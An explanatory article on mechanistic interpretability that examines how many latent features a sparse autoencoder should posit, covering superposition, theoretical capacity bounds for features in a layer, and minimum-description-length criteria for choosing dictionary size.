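# How many latent features an interpretability method should posit, and how to count them

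## What is being counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A language model, for example, passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. Researchers try to describe these lists as combinations of "features" that people can understand, such as "the text is in French" or "this line of code contains an error". Much of this work relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few components chosen from a large set. The set is called the dictionary, and each component in it is called a latent.

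Whoever trains an SAE chooses the number of latents beforehand. At moderate sizes, the SAE returns about as many working latents as it was given, so the size of the dictionary does not measure how many features the model has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a sample of ten million tokens, 2%, 35% and 65% of these latents never fired, leaving roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million that did.

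The growing idle share depends heavily on the training method, so it isn't necessarily a sign that the larger dictionaries were running out of features to find. In their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the idle share can reach 90% in large dictionaries without countermeasures, and that one set of countermeasures held it to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

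### Features as directions

A layer's activation is the list of n numbers it produces, where n is the layer's width. Each position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so counting neurons is not a way to count features, and a dictionary is needed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

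Researchers usually treat the activation as a point in n-dimensional space and look for features among all the directions in that space, not only those aligned with neurons. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which the activation is approximately a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's value on the current input.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than n features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. No two are perpendicular, so a reading along one direction picks up some of the others. This interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning only a few are present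 on any one input.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks four quantities, each far smaller than the next: the number of features active at once, the number of neurons, the total number of features, and the number of possible patterns of active features. With 1,000 features and at most three active at a time, there are already more than 166 million possible patterns. A method that mistakes patterns for features will therefore find almost as many features as it is allowed to posit.

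Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features are stored at right angles, each on its own neuron. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single readout still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

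### Two features in one dimension

The choice of readout matters more than one might expect. Shi and colleagues show why with a layer of width one. Take two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

h is 1 if only the first feature is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if neither is on. It is also 0 if both are on, so the code fails to distinguish "both" from "neither".

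To get the values back, one can use a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Each reading is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². The standard score, R², is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. That variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

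For p = 0.05 this comes to about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout can only multiply h by one constant and add another, so it can't filter out the negative values that the second feature causes. Its highest possible score is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is twice as large, which makes the squared correlation exactly one half. Since p cancels out, the linear score stays at 0.5 even when the features are rarer.

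So the same activations in this layer contain two features if an analyst reads them with a ReLU, but none if the analyst requires linear readouts with an R² of at least 0.9.

The example also shows why a network might share dimensions. If the layer stored only f₁ and the readout always returned zero for f₂, the expected squared error would be p, or 0.05. When both features share the dimension and the readout uses a ReLU, the expected squared error is 2p², or 0.005. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

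### What a sparse autoencoder does

In the toy layer the directions are known. In a trained network they are not, and an SAE has to estimate directions and values together from a large sample of activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder. For an activation h:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Wz + c

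The encoder produces z, a list of D activation values, one for each latent and most of them zero. D is the dictionary size. The matrix W has D columns, and each column is one latent's direction in activation space. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a constant c plus a few directions, each scaled by its latent's value. Training adjusts E, W, b and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, which the analyst also chooses. Fixing the length of W's columns stops training from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns. Templeton and colleagues instead prevent this by multiplying each value in the penalty by the length of its column. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each input.

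This procedure does not estimate F, the number of features in the model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explicitly distinguished D from F in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They set D to a chosen multiple of the layer width and aimed for a dictionary in which every unknown feature of the network has a close match. Such a dictionary could also contain any number of latents that match no feature. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 on a single layer of 512 neurons.

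Two statistics usually accompany D. The first is L0, the average number of latents active on one input, written k below. L0 stayed below 300 in all three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet while D grew 32-fold, so it does not indicate the dictionary's size. The second is the number of dead latents, those that never or almost never fire, and this count depends on the size of the sample. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead under the shorter test but not the longer one.

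Subtracting the dead latents still does not give a reliable count of features. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were dead, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. They thought such very rare latents were probably an artefact of SAE training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears with their paper, found no dead latents in his own SAE, but more than half of its latents were very rare. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input, 95% of them fired together.

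### Starting from a named concept

To build a linear probe, the analyst first names a property, then collects activations from inputs labelled as having it or lacking it, and fits a linear function that predicts the label. With an SAE, the latents come first and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as the difference between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones.

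The SAE has no clear advantage for known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the raw activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it came from.

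Probing cannot count more features than there are properties on the analyst's list. Within that list, it can also undercount or overcount. On the one-dimensional layer above, a linear probe would score 0.5 for a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks, so a probe may succeed on a property that the trained model never uses.

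### Seven numbers with one name

"The number of features" can therefore mean at least seven things, and an invented example shows how much the resulting counts can differ. Suppose messages to a library's help desk have eight mutually independent properties of interest, and a model processes them using a layer with three dimensions. The first dimension holds "is in French" minus "mentions a date", each true of 5% of messages. The second holds "asks a question" minus "names a book", each true of 30%. The third holds "is all in capitals", true of 5%. The layer contains no information about the other three properties, and later layers use only the second dimension.

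Suppose an analyst trains an SAE with twelve latents on this layer. Four latents each represent one of the features in the two shared dimensions. Three identical latents together represent "is all in capitals", each firing at a third of full strength, and the remaining five never fire. The penalty on activity doesn't discourage this duplication, because it is the same for three latents at a third of full strength as for one at full strength.

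| What one might count | Number here | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the data | 8 | The list of properties of interest |
| Features the model represents (F) | 5 | The model's training |
| Features a readout recovers with R² of at least 0.9 | 3 with a ReLU, 1 if linear | The type of readout and the pass mark |
| Features the model uses | 2 | The later layers |
| Latents in the dictionary (D) | 12 | The analyst |
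| Latents that ever fire | 7 | The SAE's training and the size of the sample |
| Latents active at once, on average (k) | 0.67 | How common the features are, and how the SAE divides them |

The two features in use, "asks a question" and "names a book", are the ones that the ReLU fails to recover to the required accuracy. They are common enough to collide often, and their R² is only 0.57. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer can still use a feature without reconstructing its value precisely. They grade claims about features in six steps, from weakest to strongest: some readout beats guessing; the feature is recovered to a stated accuracy; its direction is identified; a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour; intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way; and the whole account predicts cases it was not fitted to. A count of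 features means little unless it is reported with the steps each feature has passed.

The table assumes that F exists, which is a conjecture for a real model. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features. Smaller dictionaries would summarise that set more coarsely, in part through feature splitting, in which one broad latent gives way to several narrow ones as D grows. On that view, they wrote, finding the "correct number of features" is less important than it might seem.

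*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) raises the alternative that features are like a coastline, whose measured length keeps growing as the ruler gets finer. The test used networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a small logical task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With an activity penalty λ of 0.1 or somewhat more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising across every size tried, and at 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. So the idealised set may exist for a given λ, but researchers still have to justify their choice of λ. The paper treats comparisons between networks measured in the same way as more reliable than any absolute count.

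### Three grounds for calling a feature unnecessary

A proposed feature may add no information about the activations, so that the analyst can delete it without loss whatever else the dictionary contains. The five dead latents in the library example are such features.

A latent may duplicate another. Any two of the three latents for capitals can be removed if the third is kept. Real cases are seldom this clear. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that did not fire on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent fired instead. Whether these count as one feature or two depends on how different the analyst requires two features to be.

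A layer may also contain features that the model doesn't use. Deleting the dead latents and duplicates reduces the library dictionary from twelve latents to five, which equals F. Deleting the latents that later layers don't use reduces it to two. The right count is five for describing what the layer contains and two for describing what affects the output.

Testing the last ground requires an experiment on the model, because an SAE learns only from activations and could just be picking up patterns in the text. When Bricken and colleagues set the first of their Arabic latents to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

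## How many features a layer could hold in theory

If features had to lie at right angles to one another, a layer of n neurons could hold at most n of them, because perpendicular directions are linearly independent. In the smallest GPT-2 model, whose layers are 768 neurons wide, the limit would be 768 features per layer. If directions can be slightly off perpendicular, the limit is so much higher that it rules out very few dictionary sizes.

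### Room for directions

The overlap of two unit-length directions is their inner product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard random construction to show how many directions fit when all overlaps stay small. Make each direction a random list of n plus and minus signs, scaled to length one. The overlap of two such lists is an average of n coin flips, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−nμ²/2). There are fewer than F²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ as long as

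F ≤ exp(nμ²/4)

With n = 768 and μ = 0.25, this gives about 160,000 directions, each within 15 degrees of perpendicular to all the others. Raising μ to 0.3 increases the number to about 32 million, close to the size of the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Doubling n squares both numbers.

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. Among F unit-length directions in n dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

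√((F − n) / (n(F − 1)))

or more. Shi and colleagues give a short derivation. Put all the overlaps in an F × F table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to F, and at most n of them are non-zero. The squared entries of the table have the same total as the squared eigenvalues, and that total is smallest, at F²/n, when the n eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal leaves F(F − n)/n to spread over F(F − 1) entries, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average.

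For n = 768, the bound is about 0.0355 at F = 25,000, and it stays below 1/√768, or about 0.0361, however large F grows. The bound is therefore nearly the same for a layer with 25 million features as for one with 25,000.

Real arrangements usually have larger overlaps than this. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* explains that only equiangular tight frames reach the Welch bound. These are sets of directions that cover the space evenly and in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. Garg and colleagues cite a theorem by Noga Alon that keeping all overlaps among F directions below μ requires a width n of at least order log F / (μ² log(1/μ)). So for a fixed μ, the number of directions can grow exponentially with n, but no faster.

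*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the n dimensions as a budget instead. Each feature has a capacity, the fraction of a dimension it receives. For a feature with direction wᵢ, this is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all others, and 2/5 if it is one of five features arranged as a regular pentagon. The capacities add up to at most n, the number of dimensions. This limits the total capacity but not the number of features. For example, 25,000 features in 768 dimensions would average at most 0.031 of a dimension each.

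Whether such small shares are useful depends on the data. In the paper's toy model, many features receive either a whole dimension or nothing. Shi and colleagues report that sharing lowers the loss in this model only when the features' kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is above 3. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability on a fraction p of inputs, and zero on the rest, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it would have to be active on less than a third of inputs. The threshold applies to independent features and a quadratic objective, and other models could have a different one.

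How the overlaps add up matters more for reading features. Suppose 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions met the Welch bound exactly, so that every pair overlapped by 0.0355. If 28 other features were active at full strength and all interfered with the same sign, an absent feature would read as about 1, as though fully present. If the signs were random, most of the interference would cancel, and the false reading would typically be around 0.19. Much of the difference between the capacity results below comes from this gap between same-sign and random-sign interference.

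### Storing a feature and reading it back

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers have often treated as equivalent. One is linear representation, the weighted sum of directions already familiar from the linear representation hypothesis:

h = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_F a_F

Here aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i and fᵢ is its value. Linear accessibility requires that each feature can be read from h with a probe vector bᵢ. The inner product of bᵢ and h must be within ε of fᵢ on every input with at most k non-zero features, each between −1 and 1.

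Linear representation alone lets the reader use any method to recover the feature values from h. One such method is basis pursuit, from the field of compressed sensing. It chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute values from all the lists of feature values that would produce h. For suitable directions, including random ones, this exactly recovers every list with at most k non-zero values. It needs a width of O(k log(F/k)), meaning at most some constant times k log(F/k).

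This works because the difference between two lists with k non-zero values each has at most 2k non-zero values. If the layer roughly preserves the length of every list with up to 2k non-zero values, two different lists must produce different activations. Small overlaps between pairs of directions alone do not guarantee this. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. These directions are as far apart as three can be in a plane, but they add up to zero, so no method can tell "all three on" from "all off".

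*Math for AI safety* points out that basis pursuit also requires the directions to be specified in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an SAE, which has to learn them.

For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of O(k² log F) is enough, and that a width of Ω((k²/log k) log(F/k)) is necessary. The symbol Ω means at least some constant times the expression, and both constants depend on ε. At a fixed k, the number of readable features can still grow exponentially with width. Linear reading becomes expensive when many features are active at once, as the cost of quadrupling k shows:

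| Requirement | Width, up to a constant | Growth in width from k = 10 to k = 40, with F = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding, sufficient | k log(F/k) | 3.5 times |
| Linear decoding, sufficient | k² log F | 16 times |
| Linear decoding, necessary | (k²/log k) log(F/k) | 8.8 times |

### Where the square comes from

The proof that k² log F is enough uses the random directions described above, with each feature's probe equal to its representation vector. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features add a total error of less than k × ε/k = ε to a reading, even if their errors all have the same sign. Substituting μ = ε/k into the formula for random signs gives a width of about 4k² ln F / ε².

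The lower bound is harder to prove because probes and representation vectors may differ. Garg and colleagues put the inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ in an F × F matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to respond to its own feature. Its rank can't exceed n. Alon's theorem implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if n is too small, some probe responds to another feature by more than ε/k.

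One such pair is not enough for a contradiction, so the proof applies the theorem to every group of F/(4k + 1) features and finds an interfering pair in each. It then builds a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between every two that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of that size contains at least one. Averaging that minimum over the dots shows that at least one probe must respond too strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so on an input where exactly those k features are fully active, the probe is off by more than ε.

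Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to yes-or-no features, and show that it still holds when the probe has a bias and a ReLU. This is consistent with the earlier one-dimensional example, where the ReLU succeeded only on average over inputs. It failed whenever both features were on, and the bound applies to probes that must work on every input.

The theorem for graded features applies only when ε > √5 k^(3/2) / √F. At k = 100 and ε = 0.5, this requires F to be above 20 million, so the theorem sets no limit for a layer with a million features and 100 active at once. Garg and colleagues consider the condition minor because they mainly have in mind a k of about log F.

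Their work also gives a reason to be careful when identifying duplicates, because two latents with similar decoder directions can stand for different features. One can start with nearly perpendicular vectors, add one long vector to every representation vector, and add a different long vector, roughly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The representation vectors then all point in almost the same direction, and so do the probes, but each probe still responds almost only to its own feature. In their construction, an overlap of about 0.9 between representation vectors multiplies the sufficient width by 256. The arrangement is impossible if all the vectors must have a length near 1.

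### Typical inputs

A guarantee for every combination of k features covers combinations that may never occur. Two results from 2026 show that the k² is largely unnecessary if the guarantee doesn't have to cover every combination.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of active features and draws the directions at random. Each active feature then adds a random amount of interference with a variance of at most 1/n, so the total from k features is typically about √(k/n) and not k/√n. Without noise, the largest reading error stays below ε with probability 1 − δ if

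n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ)

For a million features, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,500 dimensions at k = 10 and 6,100 at k = 40. The random construction for every input requires about 22,000 dimensions at k = 10 and 354,000 at k = 40. Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, support the predicted failure rates when failures are rare.

The guarantee applies when the set of features is chosen before the random directions. Those directions will probably work well for that set, but they may work badly for others. A trained network's directions also aren't random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions. The overlap helps when both are present, but may interfere when the text is about "Christmas in July".

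*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds a similar relaxation for a ReLU readout that only has to identify which features are active. If features activate independently at random, and their directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the readout can handle up to order n/log F active features. For arbitrary combinations of active features, the paper's results allow only about √n.

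These growth rates may be a poor guide at realistic widths. Suppose an equiangular tight frame existed with n = 768 and F = 25,000. The paper's exact formula for the worst case would allow 14 active features, while its theorem for random inputs, at a 1% chance of failure, guarantees recovery only up to an average of about 1.7 active features. Random inputs can't be harder than the worst ones, so the theorem's constants must be too loose for a layer this narrow.

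### Computing with features

A layer can store features with fewer neurons than it needs to compute new ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied tasks such as computing many pairwise ANDs, for example "is in French and contains a question". Storing F yes-or-no features can take as few as O(log F) neurons when only a few are active at a time, but computing F of them takes at least Ω(√(F log F)) neurons and Ω(F log F) parameters. So n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features. For n = 768, n²/log n is about 89,000, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

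The argument relies on counting possible tasks. If a network must output the ANDs of F pairs of input features in a particular order, there are F! possible orders. A network design that can be set to produce any of them needs parameters holding about log(F!) bits, or roughly F log F. A fixed number of n × n weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds only about n² bits. Adler and Shavit also construct a network whose neuron count is within a factor of about √(log F) of the minimum.

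This seems the most promising route to a useful ceiling, because a network can contain only features that are in its input or that some layer can compute. But Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a design able to perform any task in the family. A network that performs one particular task can be smaller. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all pairwise ANDs of its inputs readable. Because the set of ANDs is fixed in advance, the construction needs fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound would require for the same number of outputs.

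Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random one-layer networks make all these ANDs readable, so a probe could find them in an untrained network.

The limit also depends on how accurately each layer passes its results to the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two methods. Hänni and colleagues' method for deeper networks keeps feature values only approximately correct, and with n neurons it can imitate circuits of width about n^(3/2). Adler and Shavit's method applies a threshold after each stage, which allows nearly n² features. For n = 768, these are about 21,000 and 590,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

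### From a ceiling to a count

A result on sufficient width shows that a layer could store F features if someone were free to choose their directions, while a result on necessary width limits how many features a layer of a given width could store. Neither gives the number of features in a real model, because a trained network may use only a small part of its capacity. The maximum is also hard to calculate, because Garg and colleagues' lower bound, like Adler and Shavit's, leaves its constant unspecified.

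Even with known constants, small errors in the inputs would change F greatly, because F is exponential in them. Take a layer just wide enough for the random construction to guarantee a million features at k = 10 and ε = 0.5. If k were really 9, the same formula would guarantee about 26 million, and if it were 11, about 91,000. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity in layers that compute whether several features are all on. Setting the bias at the midpoint instead of a better value reduces the largest possible F to its fourth root, for example, from a million to about 32.

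Researchers would have to measure k before using any of these formulas. The obvious estimate is the L0 of an SAE, but L0 depends on the analyst's choice of penalty and dictionary size. It also depends on what counts as one feature. If an analyst divides a broad feature into several that can occur together, both k and F go up. The estimate of k therefore depends partly on how the analyst has already decided to count features.

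The tolerance ε should reflect how accurately later layers need each value, which can only be determined by experiments on the model. The right ε probably differs between features, but the theorems use a single ε for all of them.

The right decoder is also uncertain. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with n₂ neurons contains only n₂ linear probes, so it can't read exponentially many features one by one. Vompa argues that a model may still read more than an SAE does. A standard SAE encodes in a single step, while transformers can decode in repeated steps. If trained language models do this, which is an open question, a layer could hold features packed too densely for a standard SAE to recover.

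Finally, any limit that holds for all decoders depends on noise. With unlimited precision, even one number could carry any amount of information. Suppose instead that each of 768 activation values lies between −1 and 1 and is meaningful only to the nearest 0.01. The layer can then carry about 5,900 bits. Specifying which 100 of a million yes-or-no features are on takes about 1,500 bits. With 100 features still on, F could rise to around 10¹⁹ before specifying them took more bits than the layer can carry. Linear reading is more demanding, because Vompa's guarantee holds only if the noise in each activation value shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log F) as features are added. In a real layer, "noise" would include any part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct, and that part changes with the size of the dictionary.

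## Parsimony and description length

A layer's capacity rules out very few dictionary sizes, so choosing among the rest requires another criterion. One candidate is parsimony, which means choosing the simplest of the dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. A dictionary can be simple in at least three ways. It can contain few latents (a small D), use few latents on each input (a small k), or let someone transmit the activations in few bits.

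In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "parsimony" only for the number of entities an explanation posits, and call the number of bits its "conciseness". They warn that counting entities is tricky because a complex entity counts the same as a simple one. For example, a latent for French text and a latent for French recipes that mention butter each add one to D.

The analyst chooses the dictionary size D, and SAE training keeps the number of active latents k small for that D. A larger dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents, so minimising k alone favours a larger D. At the extreme, the dictionary has a separate latent for every activation in the data, and k is 1.

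### Sending activations as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary by the number of bits needed to communicate a large set of activations to a receiver, who must rebuild them to within a tolerance ε. The sender uses a two-part code, transmitting the SAE's decoder once and then, for each activation, which latents are active and their values. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best SAE, which they call an MDL-SAE, is the one with the shortest total message among those whose error stays below ε.

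The shortest possible message would exploit every dependence between latents, but it would probably be impossible to interpret. One approach therefore requires independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents firing together is roughly the sum of their individual explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 312 million pairs, so nobody could study all the interactions.

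Independent additivity also settles how to count the bits. Each latent has its own code, and the total is the sum over latents. For a latent that is simply on with probability p and off otherwise, the average cost is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For latents with graded values, Ayonrinde and colleagues give a rougher upper bound:

bits per input ≤ L0 (B + log₂ D)

The sender uses B bits to encode the value of each active latent and log₂ D bits to identify it, where D is the dictionary size. Doubling the dictionary therefore adds only one bit per active latent. With B = 7 and a dictionary of 25,000 latents, doubling the dictionary shortens the message if it reduces the number of active latents from 65 to 62.

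They applied the bound to an SAE with these settings, trained on a layer of GPT-2, and compared it with two extremes. One sends the 768 raw activation values at 7 bits each. The other uses a dictionary with one entry for every possible input, which they take to be every sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257.

| Code | D | Active at once | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
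| SAE | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible input | about 10⁶⁰² | 1 | 2,006 |

Each measure of simplicity is lowest in a different row. Raw activations have the smallest D, the one-entry code has the smallest k, and the SAE has the shortest message.

*Interpretability as Compression* lists 13,993 bits for the last row, but its formula gives 2,006. Identifying one of the entries takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and the value takes 7 more. The printed figure multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. When a reader of the forum version asked about the number, the reply confirmed that the team had multiplied by 7 and pointed out that even 1,999 bits exceeds the SAE's 1,405. With the corrected figure, the SAE still ranks first, but the two extremes swap positions.

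A bigger problem for the comparison is that the SAE misses 7% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat unfair. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code that is allowed to lose 7% of a value's variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits per value, which is about 1,470 bits for 768 values. At equal accuracy, the raw activations might therefore need about as many bits as the SAE's code, or fewer if some neurons are correlated. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound, so we can't tell from these numbers which code is shorter.

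### Paying for the dictionary

The one-entry code also seems long only because its dictionary has an entry for every possible input, and a real data set contains far fewer inputs. With a billion tokens, the sender could identify each entry in 30 bits and send its value in 7, or 37 bits per token. This is far fewer than the SAE needs, unless the bits needed to send the dictionary are also counted.

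Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the bits needed to send the decoder, because the sender transmits it only once and its share per token shrinks as the data grow. With the one-entry code, that share doesn't shrink, because every new token adds an entry. At 8 bits per number, an entry of 768 numbers takes 6,144 bits, more than the raw activation it replaces.

For the SAE, 25,000 such dictionary entries take about 154 million bits. Spread over a million tokens, this adds 154 bits per token, or 11% of the 1,405 bits for the latents. That share falls below 1% at about 11 million tokens. Below about 109,000 tokens, the dictionary takes more bits than the rest of the message.

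Choosing D, though, requires knowing whether one more latent would shorten the total description. Suppose a new latent replaces two that often fire together, saving 21.6 bits each time it fires. Adding it takes 6,144 bits once. It also slightly increases the bits needed to identify every other latent, by a total of about 0.004 bits per token. With 100,000 tokens of data, the new latent has to fire about once in 330 tokens to be worth including. With a billion tokens, once in about 5,800 is enough. So a latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens belongs in the dictionary for the larger sample but not for the smaller one, even though the model is the same.

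### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, small images of handwritten digits. They fixed the mean squared error at 0.0150 and trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to reach it. They then rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by about 0.0001, and added up the entropies of the rounded values.

In narrow dictionaries with many active latents, the message was long because the sender had to transmit many values. The latents looked like small fragments of digits or, in the densest cases, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis finds. In wide dictionaries with few active latents, most of the message was used to identify which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the data. The shortest message came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose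 latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

It is encouraging that the minimum falls at an intermediate dictionary size and not at the widest one tested. But the judgement that strokes are the right parts is based on looking at pictures, and the experiment used images of digits, not a language model's activations. It also left out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which is harder to justify here because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, the decoder for a dictionary of 1,000 latents would add about 65 bits per image. Including these bits would favour a narrower dictionary.

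The best size may also change with ε. In the forum discussion, a reader asked whether one SAE could be better than another at low accuracy but worse at high accuracy. The authors expected that it could if every latent's values have the same precision, but they had not tested this rigorously. They would still prefer one suitable SAE, perhaps with a hierarchy inside it, to a set of SAEs at different resolutions.

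### Why sparsity rewards composed latents

Minimising L0 can add latents that carry no extra information. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two on-or-off features, A and B. A dictionary with one latent for each reconstructs every input, adding the two directions when both are present. A dictionary with three latents, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both", gives the same reconstructions, because the direction of its third latent is the sum of the other two.

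With two latents, L0 is p_A + p_B, the sum of the features' probabilities. With three, only one latent is ever active at a time, so L0 falls by the probability that both features are present. Minimising L0 therefore selects three latents whenever A and B ever occur together. The number of bits depends on how often they do. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs:

| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
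|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The features are independent in the 1% row. The two codes are equally long when both features are present on about 2.5% of inputs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. When the features occur together more often than that, the three-latent code is shorter.

Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the third latent justified when the features are strongly correlated. Adding it may be sensible for summarizing the data, but it makes description length unreliable for counting features. If the model represents A and B separately, F is two in both rows of the table, yet the shortest code has two latents in one row and three in the other.

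The difference arises only because each latent has its own code. If the sender could encode all the latents jointly, the 8% case would take 0.680 bits with either dictionary. Independent additivity, which Ayonrinde and colleagues adopted so that people could interpret the latents, therefore also makes the number of bits depend on the choice between two latents and three.

Independent features can lead to composed latents too. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by a colour (red, blue or green) and a shape (circle, triangle or square). Six latents are enough, but a larger SAE could memorise the nine combinations instead. Smith's concern is that a longer catalogue of latents would then reflect less understanding, not more. (Meta-SAEs, which decompose one SAE's latents with another SAE, look for compositions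 of this kind.)

Description length doesn't prevent the memorisation here. If every input contains one coloured shape and all nine combinations are equally likely, six separately coded latents, for three colours and three shapes, take 6 × H(1/3), or 5.51 bits. Nine latents, one per combination, take 9 × H(1/9), or 4.53 bits. The six need more bits because coding them separately takes no account of each shape having exactly one colour. A code that sends one choice among three colours and one among three shapes needs 3.17 bits, the same as an ideal code for the nine combinations. Six latents would then have the shorter total description only because their dictionary has three fewer entries.

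The number of latents in the shortest message depends on which kinds of structure the code can exploit. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with "animal" and "bird". Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a bird. Encoding two overlapping latents separately takes 0.610 bits. If one latent covers birds and the other covers only the remaining animals, it takes 0.544 bits, which is one reason for absorption. A hierarchical code, which encodes the bird latent only when the animal latent is on, takes 0.541 bits and keeps the general latent intact. But its L0 is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the split into birds and other animals, so training for sparsity alone would never select it.

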